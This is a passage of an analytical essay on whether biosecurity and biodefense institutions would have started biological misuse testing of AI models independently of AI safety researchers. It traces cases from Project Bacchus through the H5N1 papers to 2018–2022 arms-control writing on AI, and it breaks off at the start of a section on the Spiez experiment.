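# Biosecurity and national-security actors as independent drivers of biological misuse testing of AI models

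## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

Biological misuse testing is any structured attempt to find out whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause harm with biology, including by making a biological weapon. Most of the models in question are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Others are biological design tools, which learn from biological data, such as sequences or structures, and predict or design biological molecules or genomes. AI companies commissioned their first such tests of language models in 2022 and 2023, and the practice has since become routine. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that many leading companies have committed to testing their systems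 regularly for dangerous capabilities, including chemical and biological ones. The tests are part of the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

Two groups had reasons to start testing AI models for biological misuse. The biosecurity community consists of the people and institutions that work to prevent deliberate or accidental biological harm, including arms controllers, biodefense offices and health-security centers. The AI safety community consists of the people and institutions whose stated purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including some staff of AI companies. The historical question of who started the testing is separate from the counterfactual question of whether biosecurity think tanks, biodefense offices and national laboratories would have started it without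 AI safety researchers. For example, AI safety researchers could have started the testing even if the biosecurity institutions would have done so without them.

### How one tests a model

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published a taxonomy that sorts biological tests of AI models into red-team exercises, benchmarks and controlled studies. To see how these differ, suppose a newspaper offers a prize for solving its crossword and worries that a chatbot will help contestants cheat.

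Red teaming means probing a system as an adversary would, to find harmful behavior before others do. The newspaper would ask an experienced crossword setter to spend an afternoon posing as a contestant and trying to get the answers out of the chatbot. When it refuses, she tries a different approach. She can follow up any odd reply, so she may find a weakness that nobody had thought to look for, and she learns how well the safeguards work. But her verdict depends heavily on her skill, and another setter might reach a different one.

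A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks. The newspaper would write 200 clues, give them to every chatbot on the market and count the right answers. Software can do most of the marking, and the newspaper can rerun the test on each new model and compare the scores. But a score of 90 percent doesn't show whether the chatbot makes cheating any easier, since contestants may already be able to look up the answers in a dictionary or on a website.

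An uplift study answers that last question. Uplift is how much better a person performs a harmful task with a model than with other tools, usually the internet. An uplift study is an experiment that measures this by comparing people who have a model with a control group that has none. The newspaper would recruit 200 amateur solvers and split them at random into two equal groups. Everyone could use the internet, but only one group could also use the chatbot. If 60 of the hundred people with the chatbot finished the puzzle, and 50 of the hundred without it, the uplift would be ten percentage points. Without the control group, the figure of 60 would mean little. The ten-point gap could also be due to chance. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least that wide would still appear in roughly one such study in six. Uplift studies therefore need many participants, which makes them slow and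 expensive.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison for danger instead of skill, using the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. Much of biology, unlike a crossword, can't be done on paper alone because it depends on tacit knowledge, laboratory skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that assessments of biological weapons have often overlooked this knowledge, and that a chatbot's written instructions are unlikely to be enough for a usable weapon. Researchers can run an uplift study at a desk, where participants write plans or answer questions, or in a laboratory, where they handle materials. An improvement that a model produces in a desk study may not carry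 over to laboratory work.

### The biosecurity community around 2022

Biosecurity rules were nearly a century old by 2022. Peppin and colleagues trace them from the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a response to the weapons of the First World War, through the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, to measures governments took after attacks by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States and several natural outbreaks. These later measures mostly cover laboratory safety and security and the monitoring of certain materials and techniques.

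The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) covers natural, accidental and deliberate biological incidents. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has called the effort fragmented. HSToday's *National Biodefense Strategy Hampered by Muddled Roles and Responsibilities, GAO Finds* lists eight agencies with a part in the work, including the departments of health, agriculture, defense and homeland security. One agency told auditors that it had no full-time staff for its share. Anyone in these agencies who wanted to test a chatbot would have had to compete for attention with work on influenza, laboratory accidents and the aftermath of Covid-19.

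The actors outside government included nonprofits such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Council on Strategic Risks. They also included consultancies that did technical work on biological risk, such as Gryphon Scientific, whose managing director was Rocco Casagrande. Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection* includes a study of China's biotechnology industry and a call for federal funding of biosafety research. Much of the nonprofits' work concerned rules and norms. When the 2022 strategy appeared, NTI (2022) welcomed it as an attempt to raise standards of biosafety and biosecurity at home and abroad. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Preventing Catastrophic Bioterrorism* cites a 2021 index in which 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research, meaning research that can be used for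 both beneficial and harmful ends.

Biodefense officials wrote plans across agencies, rehearsed them in exercises that simulated an attack or outbreak, and recorded the failures in after-action reports. GAO drew on such plans and reports, dated 2009 to 2019, to review how well the country had prepared. Officials who rehearse an attack to find weak points are already doing something close to red teaming, although they are testing a government's response rather than software.

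Many in the field were also wary of publishing because of information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. Biosecurity experts disagree about how far to guard against these hazards. 80,000 Hours' *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* (2024) draws on anonymous interviews with more than a dozen experts, some of whom wanted more openness so that others could help solve problems, while others stressed tight control. They also disagreed about AI. One thought it might greatly accelerate biological risk, another doubted that it mattered as much in biosecurity as elsewhere, and a third said it was in a phase of hype. Experts were still divided in 2024, after the first tests had appeared, so it would be a mistake to assume that they shared a single view of AI two years earlier.

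### The AI safety community around 2022

AI safety was younger and far smaller. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether an AI more capable than its makers might cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into a research program with five topics: harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision of tasks too large for people to check, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions change. All five concern a system that goes wrong, whereas biological misuse testing concerns a person who sets out to do harm with a system that works. An account of how AI safety researchers came to do such testing therefore has to explain how they moved from studying accidents to studying misuse.

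*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, a forum post of September 2022, counts about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people in policy and other non-technical work. The uncertainty is large, and the post's own tables add up to 363, with a range from 140 to 761. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described a nascent community with no independent conference, whose researchers met in workshops at the larger machine-learning conferences and spent much of their effort forecasting what future AI would be able to do.

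Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They call the community an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They trace its foundations to effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that the far future carries great moral weight) and the study of existential risk. They also describe how its members spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia and may have lost some of academia's strengths. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)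 summarizes the case of other critics, who say that these ties made the community ideologically uniform and excluded outsiders.

That criticism is one reason the origin of biological misuse testing matters. If the concern came only from a small, close-knit group, a skeptic may attribute it to the group's prior beliefs, but it has a second source if biodefense experts reached it separately, from their own experience with weapons and outbreaks.

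### People and organizations in both

The biosecurity and AI safety communities overlapped well before anyone tested chatbots for biological misuse. Görlitz, Grimm, Götting and other contributors compiled a *Map of the biosecurity landscape* in about 2023, and at least five organizations on it also appear in the 2022 count of AI safety researchers: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown, the research group Rethink Priorities, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. People who study the worst threats to humanity tend to include both engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and sometimes hire for both within the same organization. The *Map* separates European think tanks that focus explicitly on catastrophic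 or existential pandemics from those concerned with general preparedness or biological weapons, and the first group is closest to AI safety.

Even so, membership is a matter of degree. The 2022 count includes ten researchers at CSET, but a commenter on the post objected that CSET does not focus on AI safety at all.

Staff of AI companies are harder to classify. The 2022 count includes 75 people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, about a fifth of its total, because their work fitted the post's definition, which was reducing existential risk from advanced AI. *Stop calling them labs* argues that these firms are technology companies, though some employees work in genuine research groups inside them. Some people in AI safety go further and argue that most safety work at a company ends up serving or excusing the next product, whatever the researcher intended. Others reply that companies have published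 some of the field's best-known research.

AI safety has no agreed definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest candidate, that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how AI safety researchers and organizations talk. The definition would also be useless here, because any biodefense laboratory that tested a chatbot for biological misuse would become part of AI safety, making testing without AI safety impossible by definition.

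Classifying people by the purpose they stated before the test works better than classifying them by employer. A company employee with a record of work on catastrophic AI risk counts as an AI safety researcher, but a company lawyer who orders a test because she fears a scandal does not, and neither does the company as a whole. Some cases will remain doubtful, particularly where a firm's leaders had both motives.

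### Taking the question apart

The Frontier Model Forum's brief ends with an admittedly incomplete list of 18 published resources on biological testing from 2023 and 2024. Nine come from AI companies. The others come from university researchers, nonprofits such as the think tank RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the British and American government institutes for AI safety. But a byline identifies only who published the work. "Originating" the practice covers four contributions, which can come from different people.

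Raising the concern means arguing that an AI model might help someone cause biological harm. The evidence that someone did this is a dated article, speech or briefing. Asking for a test is a further step, because a person alarmed about AI and biology might instead call for export controls or closer checks on DNA orders. The evidence of asking is a request, a contract, a grant or a law. Supplying the expertise means writing the questions and judging the answers, which takes someone who can tell a dangerous answer from a merely confident one.

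Access to the model is the contribution that outsiders could least supply themselves. Anyone can question a chatbot once it is on sale. According to the Forum, however, many biological tests other than tests of safeguards use a model that has finished training but has no protections yet. Unless a company publishes the model itself for anyone to run, that version exists only inside the company, as does any model before its release. A biodefense office that had the concern, the wish to test and the biologists could therefore still have had only the public product to test.

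The counterfactual also has to specify what is removed. The useful version keeps the models and their release dates as they were, but removes the people whose stated purpose was to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, along with the money and arguments they brought to biological testing. Removing AI safety ideas altogether would change too much to reason about, because those ideas influenced the founding of some of the companies that build these models, and without them the models might not exist either.

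The question is whether testing would have happened in that world and, if so, when and in what form. Timing matters because a test finished a year after a model's release can describe what the public already has but can't change the release. The form matters too. Given its habits, the biosecurity community might have run an exercise with a classified report instead of a published score, or studied biological design tools instead of chatbots. Anyone who says that biodefense "would have done it anyway" should therefore specify what kind of testing they mean and when it would have happened.

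All of this depends on knowing when biosecurity actors acted independently, because two actors who have conferred provide little more evidence than one. Three checks help establish independence, and they apply to every episode from the 1990s onward.

The first is who the people were, meaning their training, earlier posts and previous work. The *STREAM* standard shows why job titles need checking, because the paper can't be assigned to a single community. Two of its eight authors work at SecureBio, two at METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities), two at GovAI (a center for research on AI governance) and one at Stanford, and one is independent.

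Independence also depends on who paid for the work. Open Philanthropy has funded both biosecurity and AI safety, and according to the *Map* it has made more than 110 biosecurity grants worth over $200 million, so a biosecurity organization's name on a study does not establish independence from AI safety money. People have argued since 2023 about how much influence such funding brings. At a minimum, a grant that creates a new team for AI work is different from a grant to an institution that was already doing the work on its own initiative.

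The third check is whose ideas they cited. An analyst who reasons from the Biological Weapons Convention and the history of state weapons programs probably came to AI through different influences than one who cites Bostrom. This check is the weakest of the three, because people borrow ideas without saying so and officials often cannot publish their sources. Dates help correct for this. A biodefense office's warning from before AI safety researchers took up biology is better evidence of independence than any citation, while a later warning needs support from the other two checks.

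## 1999–2018: How biodefense institutions tested new threats before AI

Biodefense institutions faced several alarming technologies before language models. Their responses give a rough base rate for how often and how quickly they tested new threats without prompting from AI safety researchers. Those researchers had no known part in any of these episodes, so the independence of the responses is not in doubt. It is less clear how closely each response resembled a test and whose cooperation it needed.

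### Project Bacchus

In 1999 and 2000 the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that works against weapons of mass destruction, ran a mock germ-weapon plant in an old recreation hall at the Nevada Test Site. It called the exercise Project Bacchus. Enemark writes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* that the exercise was meant to find out whether a would-be terrorist could assemble an anthrax plant from commercial materials and equipment without the American or any other government noticing. The agency's first concern was whether the plant could be detected. The project's full title refers to "signatures", the traces that might reveal such a plant to an outsider, and the defense website GlobalSecurity, in *Nevada Test Site*, describes the building as a practice target for sensors on the ground, in aircraft and in space.

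An agency spokeswoman told AlterNet (*A Visit to a Government Germ Factory*, 2001) that the team bought its equipment on the open market and ran the plant twice, in November 1999 and August 2000. The team grew harmless bacteria that behave somewhat like anthrax and released none. AlterNet puts the cost at $1.6 million, while *Nevada Test Site* puts it at roughly $1 million and dates the program's start to 1997.

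According to Enemark, the plant worked and produced about two pounds of the harmless substitute. The WMD Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011), from a nonprofit led by two former senators, adds that the intelligence agencies would have found such a plant extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to detect. The agency had more or less expected that, but was surprised that people with no background in biological weapons, and no access to the secret files of the old American weapons program, had made a significant quantity of high-quality material. The WMD Center calls this the first hard evidence that a group without state backing could do so.

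The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In 2001 the spokeswoman refused to say whether the plant had given off any signatures, and the WMD Center published its account a decade later, while arguing for better preparedness. The Pentagon confirmed in 2001 that the plant existed and had made only harmless substitutes, but the details of what it produced depend heavily on one team of journalists. Enemark warns that the public record on Bacchus seems to rest on that team, which slightly overstates the problem. The participants also may not have been amateurs. The spokeswoman said that the work took some knowledge of microbiology and of the equipment, and that somebody like her, with no technical training, would find it difficult. Bacchus is therefore evidence about technically trained people who are new to weapons.

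### How Bacchus differs from an uplift study

Bacchus tested whether a small team could do the job, whereas an uplift study tests how much difference a particular tool makes. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), for example, each participant spent three days attempting harmless laboratory tasks, either with the internet alone or with the internet and ChatGPT.

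Bacchus had no comparison group. To find out how much the commercial market had helped, the agency would have needed a second team with the same training and budget but without the modern equipment.

Bacchus's design was reasonable for its own question, though, because a single success is enough to show that something can be done. Bacchus also covered the physical work, from buying the equipment to finishing the product, where tacit knowledge matters most. Its organizers had to decide how skilled the participants should be, as designers of uplift studies also must. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the later experiments, notes that the size of any uplift may depend on what the users already know.

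Of the tests AI companies now use, red teaming is the closest to Bacchus. Biodefense officials already used the term. Tucker (2004), in *Biological Threat Assessment*, traces it to the Cold War, when "red" stood for the Soviet Union and its allies, and says that in biodefense it covered anything from written scenarios and computer models to laboratory work on new pathogens. Enemark describes scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory who simulated smallpox attacks on model cities and talked in 2005 of trying to be the best terrorists they could. So biodefense staff did not get the idea of playing the adversary from AI researchers.

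### The controversy

On September 4, 2001, about a year after the second run of Bacchus, *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed it in the *New York Times*, along with two other secret projects. In one, the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. In the other, the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had modified, to see whether the American vaccine still worked against it.

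The legal argument was about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but allows protective work. Enemark gives two readings of Bacchus. On the generous reading, the United States made a small amount of a harmless substance for a peaceful purpose, which was to learn what its enemies could do. On the strict reading, the treaty also bans equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, whatever the owner intends, and the Pentagon had assembled everything except the dangerous microbe. Enemark concludes that the project's legality was questionable at best. The White House called the research purely defensive (RFE/RL, 2001), and the Pentagon's spokeswoman said the country had complied with the treaty in all instances (USINFO, 2001). James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, told the *Times* that the research as described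 to him was "foolish, but not illegal."

Other governments said little in public. *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* (Brugger, 2001) quotes a European official who worried that other countries would now find it easier to pass off suspicious work as biodefense. Tucker adds that the United States had left the secret projects out of the annual declarations that treaty members use to reassure one another.

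Former Clinton officials told Miller and colleagues that the Pentagon had not reported the germ plant even to the White House. Biodefense institutions that "would have tested AI anyway" might also have kept their results secret. A secret test of a chatbot might have informed the Pentagon, but it could have made the chatbot safer only if somebody passed the findings to the company that made it.

### Testing becomes a routine

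The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 turned these scattered projects into a standing program. Tucker reports that federal spending on civilian biodefense rose from $414 million at the time of the attacks to a requested $7.6 billion for 2005. In April 2004 President George W. Bush signed a directive requiring the Department of Homeland Security to assess new biological threats every two years. The directive's unclassified summary mentions red teaming as a way to understand scientific trends that adversaries might exploit. The department also set up a center at Fort Detrick in Maryland with a unit to study threats in the laboratory.

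The department finished its first bioterrorism risk assessment in January 2006, according to *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007). It used a probabilistic method, which generally means estimating how likely different attacks are and how much harm each would do, and the department intended the results to guide its research priorities. In 2007, a further directive called for a single assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. By then the American government had an official duty to anticipate biological threats and a laboratory for studying them.

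Agencies with a duty to look ahead did not test every new technology. Gerald Parker, who ran the Homeland Security office responsible for threat analysis, said the new center would not make pathogens more dangerous just to see what would happen. It might examine such a pathogen if it had validated information that somebody had already made one. The CIA had similarly hesitated over the Russian strain because it had no specific report of an adversary trying to weaponize it. Under that standard, agencies would not have tested chatbots until they knew a terrorist was using one. Bacchus is a counterexample, since a spokeswoman for the agency that ran it insisted that no imminent threat had prompted it.

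Tucker doubted that such exercises could predict much. He warned of "mirror-imaging", the assumption that an enemy would approach a technical problem the way the analyst does. A biologist who tests a chatbot runs the same risk, because she asks the questions a biologist would think of.

### From synthetic poliovirus to screening DNA orders

In 2002, virologists at Stony Brook built a poliovirus from commercially available materials, without using any part of a natural virus. Policymakers worried that terrorists could do the same. Vogel (2013), in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, found that the experiment depended on the team's practiced ability to judge by sight and feel when one preparation was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment even with the materials and written instructions.

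Vogel's larger complaint was that intelligence agencies paid attention to what someone could buy or read and neglected tacit knowledge. The agencies did seek technical advice. The Defense Intelligence Agency created a scientific advisory group on biological and chemical threats in 1998, and the office of the Director of National Intelligence set up a panel of outside biologists in 2006. Well before 2022, then, the government had access to people who could judge a chatbot's answers. But Vogel found no sign that the panel had brought in social scientists who study how laboratory skills spread. Without them, advisers might have recognized that a chatbot's answer was correct more quickly than they could judge whether a novice could act on it.

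Scientists themselves responded to dual-use research mainly through the National Academies, which advise the American government on science. Their 2004 report, known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink, identified seven kinds of experiment whose results would be particularly worrying (*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, 2024). It recommended that experts review such experiments before scientists carried them out, and that the government appoint a board to advise on them. In 2007 that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, in effect observed that nearly all life science could count as dual-use. It therefore proposed a narrower category, "dual-use research of concern", for work that someone could directly misapply to cause harm (Warmbrod et al., *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*, 2023).

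*The Guardian* ran the best-known early test of whether companies that sell made-to-order DNA would notice a dangerous order. In June 2006 it reported that it had ordered a short, harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and received it at a private address in London. Some companies already checked their orders, but the industry had no common standard until a group of the larger firms adopted one in 2009. In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance that asked sellers to check both the sequence and the customer. There were still no binding rules when policymakers returned to DNA screening years later as part of AI policy.

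*The Guardian*'s test needed no security clearance and almost no money. Biodefense agencies could have run it in 2002, but if they did, they never published the result.

### The bird flu papers

Governments moved much faster over influenza. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, found that they could alter the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. In December the advisory board asked the two journals concerned to leave out the details. In January 2012 flu researchers around the world agreed to pause such work, and the pause lasted a year. The board changed its mind about publication in March after seeing revised papers, and both appeared in full that spring and summer.

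The board was reviewing manuscripts, so it never established whether anyone else could repeat the work. The danger of publication depended largely on the tacit knowledge behind the experiments, but the board had no good way to assess that knowledge and had to rely on judgment alone.

Within months, in March 2012, the US government told its agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment similar to those on the Fink report's list. A second policy, in force from September 2015, gave universities and other research institutions a similar duty. In October 2014 the government also paused new funding for some work that might make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for such proposals.

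These rules relied mainly on funding for enforcement. A laboratory that ignored them risked losing its federal grants, but they largely did not apply to one that took no federal money for life science. The Dutch government instead required Fouchier to obtain an export license before he sent his paper abroad. Neither approach settled whether such experiments should be allowed, and Warmbrod et al. describe years of dispute between those who wanted to ban them, those who wanted to ban some of them, and those who thought good laboratory safety was enough.

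### The 2018 ranking of synthetic biology

By 2018 the Pentagon wanted to know which advances in synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts, deserved the most concern. It asked the National Academies, whose report *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* judged each capability under four headings:

- **Usability of the technology:** how easily someone could use it, and how mature it is.
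- **Usability as a weapon:** whether the product could cause serious harm outside a laboratory.
- **Requirements of actors:** the skills, resources and organization that a group would need.
- **Potential for mitigation:** how well governments and doctors could prevent, detect or respond to an attack.

Experts sorted the capabilities by relative concern, without running experiments or assigning probabilities. They placed re-creating known disease-causing viruses among the capabilities of greatest concern, partly because the technology was already mature.

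The report linked computing to both threats and defenses. The committee counted design software among the tools of synthetic biology and urged defense officials to use computational methods to prevent, detect and trace attacks. It did not rank machine learning as a separate capability, and the report did not propose testing an AI model. Meanwhile, arms-control analysts were beginning to discuss AI elsewhere, including at the Spiez conferences in Switzerland.

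Even so, the framework could easily account for chatbots. If a model gives a novice advice that would otherwise take years of training, it lowers the requirements of actors. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* proposed in 2024 that officials update the ranking in this way, technology by technology. The paper also suggested that AI may affect the laboratory stages of an attack in ways that matter more than its effect on planning, because planning is already easy. It questioned whether anyone could reliably quantify the change, and argued that nobody should create dangerous pathogens merely to test an AI tool.

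### How long each step took

The table shows how many years passed between the first demonstration of a capability and each kind of response. Binding rules here include conditions of federal funding.

| Capability | Demonstration | Government test | Voluntary check | Binding US rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plant from commercial equipment | 1999 | 1999, the demonstration itself (0 years) | None known | None known |
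| Vaccine-resistant anthrax strain | 1995 | Planned by 2001 (6 years) | None known | 2012, for federally funded work (17 years) |
| Virus built from synthetic DNA | 2002 | None known; newspaper test in 2006 (4 years) | Industry standard in 2009 (7 years); federal guidance in 2010 (8 years) | No duty to screen orders by the end of 2018 (over 16 years) |
| H5N1 that spreads through the air | 2011 | None known; expert review in 2011 (under 1 year) | Researchers' pause in 2012 (under 1 year) | 2012 for federal agencies (under 1 year); 2015 for institutions (4 years) |

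Four cases are too few for a meaningful average, and all four are famous, which probably makes the institutions look more alert than they were. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because an unpublished test appears in the table as no test. Bacchus would be missing if journalists had not found out about it.

The government acted quickly when it could do the work itself, as with Bacchus, or when it paid for the research, as with H5N1. It was slow when private companies controlled the technology, as with DNA synthesis. Language models are most like DNA synthesis because private companies make them and sell access to the public. If testing of language models followed the DNA synthesis timetable, counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the first outside test would come in 2026 and voluntary federal guidance in 2030.

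That forecast is too crude to rely on. Anyone with an internet connection can question a public chatbot within minutes of its release, and biodefense was a far larger enterprise in 2022 than in 2002, so at least one biodefense laboratory would probably have tried a chatbot within a year or two. But the DNA case makes it less likely that such trials would quickly have become standard practice across the industry.

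The Russian anthrax strain is a better guide to AI models that a company has not yet released. Russian scientists disclosed the strain in 1995, and American officials then asked for a sample. Miller and colleagues report that Russia repeatedly promised one but never sent it, so by 2001 the Pentagon was preparing to make its own copy. A biodefense office that wanted to test an unreleased AI model would also have had to ask the owner. If the company refused, the office could not easily have made a copy, because it would have had to train a comparable model from scratch. The record from 1999 to 2018 shows that biodefense institutions had the motive and skills to test new threats, but it contains no case of them testing a private company's product before it went on sale.

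## 2018–2022: Arms-control and biosecurity analysts turn to AI

In the four years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, arms-control and biosecurity analysts published a modest amount about AI, mostly on how governments should monitor the technology or rank its risks. The exception began in 2021, when a Swiss defense laboratory asked a small drug company to talk about how somebody could misuse its kind of software, and the company decided to try misusing its own.

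### What "Bio Plus X" expected from machine learning

*Bio Plus X* (Brockmann, Bauer and Boulanin, 2019) examined how advances in biology might combine with 3D printing, AI and robotics. The three researchers worked at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an arms-control institute founded in 1966, and the German Foreign Office paid for the study. The study grew out of a September 2018 session at a security conference in Stockholm and several briefing papers by outside experts.

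Brockmann and colleagues described machine learning as a way to find patterns in large amounts of data. Biologists were already using it to work out what genes do and to predict who might develop a disease. The researchers saw three risks related to weapons. Analysis of genetic and medical records might one day let an attacker design a weapon that harmed only particular people. Software might also help someone alter a pathogen to make it more dangerous. The companies collecting this personal data were also a target for thieves, who might use the data for fraud or, in theory, for a targeted weapon.

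They nevertheless concluded that the effect of these technologies on biological weapons "should not be exaggerated". They reasoned that a targeted weapon would take so much money, data and expertise that only a well-resourced group would attempt it, and that most people who want to kill a particular person would use a gun or poison. Turning a computer design into a living organism also takes laboratory skill that most terrorist groups don't have.

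Their reassurance depended on the assumption that specialists would use the software. The systems they described read medical scans, predicted disease or searched data for anomalies, which mainly helps a specialist who already knows what to ask. They also mentioned programs that write realistic stories, but the danger they saw was fakery. They were counting on scarce expertise as a barrier, and a chatbot that could coach a beginner would weaken it. It would be unfair to blame them for missing this, because in early 2019 the best public language models could produce a plausible paragraph but could not be trusted with a technical question.

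They recommended that each government set up a "Biology Plus X" working group across its ministries and map the universities and companies doing relevant work, and that the Biological Weapons Convention have a scientific advisory board, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They also wanted universities to require science students to take courses in ethics, law and biosafety, and companies that sell automated laboratory services to keep lists of trusted customers. They did not recommend testing AI models. The closest proposal was for more audits of companies, but those auditors would check whether a firm obeyed export controls and would have no reason to examine what its software could do.

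One reason may be how Brockmann and colleagues pictured the AI industry. They recognized that large companies led it, but also thought that entering it cost little, that researchers published freely, and that a student could write a game-changing algorithm in a bedroom. If dangerous software can come from anywhere, it makes sense to focus on education and professional norms. Testing individual models becomes more attractive when a few companies make all the most capable ones, as was largely the case for language models by 2022.

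*Bio Plus X* largely passes the three checks of independence. Arms-control researchers wrote it with funding from a foreign ministry, and they reasoned mainly from treaties, export controls and the National Academies' work on synthetic biology. The one small exception is a footnote on AI's history of hype and disappointment, which cites a 2016 Open Philanthropy article about past AI forecasts. Open Philanthropy is a major funder of AI safety, but Brockmann and colleagues used the article as a reason for caution about AI's promises and took no argument about biology from it.

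### Frameworks for judging new technology

Other institutions were working on how to assess any new technology that might help a weapons maker. An appendix to the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018) describes a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through a scenario, at the Pentagon's National Defense University. The university had divided the development of a biological weapon into steps, and the participants considered at which steps gene editing would give an attacker more capability. An uplift study addresses nearly the same question about a chatbot, but by counting successes and failures, whereas the university relied on expert opinion.

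In October 2018 the university published a paper by Natasha Bajema on weapons of mass destruction in the digital age. Brockmann and colleagues cited it on how 3D printing might help conceal a weapons program. The university belongs to the Defense Department, and its exercise concerned gene editing, so there is little reason to suspect that AI safety ideas motivated the exercise. Because it concerned gene editing, the exercise is also only indirect evidence of what the Pentagon would have done with a language model.

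Biosecurity writers who did mention AI were often worried about data. *Converging and emerging threats to health security* (2017) included data science and advanced computing among the fields merging with biology, and called for cross-disciplinary risk analysis. Its digital examples were ransomware attacks on hospitals and other cybercrime. *Cyberbiosecurity* (2019) had a section on AI in biotechnology, and the new threats it identified there were to the privacy and storage of information. An analyst with this concern would test whether a company's database was secure, but would have no particular reason to test whether its software could help someone make a weapon.

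Diplomats and scientists connected with the Biological Weapons Convention faced a more basic problem, because the treaty had no standing body of scientists to assess new technology. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, held a meeting where participants applied risk frameworks to examples of scientific advances and worked on a similar framework for benefits. Bowman, Husbands and colleagues (2020) explored qualitative frameworks, in which experts reason through a fixed set of questions without calculating probabilities. One of the six authors was Daniel Feakes, who headed the treaty's support unit at the United Nations. Two others worked for the National Academies, and another, Nancy Connell, worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which by then had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. That funding is a weak link to AI safety, particularly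 as the paper was about science and technology in general.

The same issue of the journal *Health Security* carried a paper specifically about AI. In *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology*, O'Brien and Nelson (2020) argued that nobody was likely to understand the combined risks by studying either field alone. They set out what a good assessment would need, tested three published frameworks on examples from AI and biotechnology, and proposed a hybrid.

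An official can use a framework like this to decide which questions to ask, such as how much skill an attacker would still need. The official can then answer them by consulting experts or running an experiment. O'Brien and Nelson ran no experiment, but they argued, in a journal that biodefense officials read, that AI needed its own assessment method.

The paper at first appears to be strong evidence that the biosecurity community came to AI independently, because both authors had worked in health security. Cassidy Nelson is a physician who worked on infectious disease in Australia and did biosecurity research at Oxford before becoming head of biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, according to the center's page *Cassidy Nelson*. John T. O'Brien did laboratory research on detecting viruses and then worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, according to the Bipartisan Commission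 on Biodefense's page *John T. O'Brien, MS*.

But O'Brien's next post was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he studied AI's implications for biosecurity. The institute, founded by Nick Bostrom and funded in part by Open Philanthropy, was one of the main centers of AI safety research. The overlap between biosecurity and AI safety circles extended beyond O'Brien and Nelson. Also in 2020, Nelson co-wrote a survey of coming developments in bioengineering with Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific and researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. O'Brien and Nelson's paper is therefore evidence that people trained in biosecurity found its subject important, but not that they would have done so without an AI safety institute to work in.

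### The Spiez experiment

Spiez Laboratory, part of Switzerland's defense department, is the country's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The Swiss government set up a conference series there called Convergence. Every two years, scientists and disarmament experts meet for three days to discuss how new chemistry and biology could do harm, and what this means for the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons.

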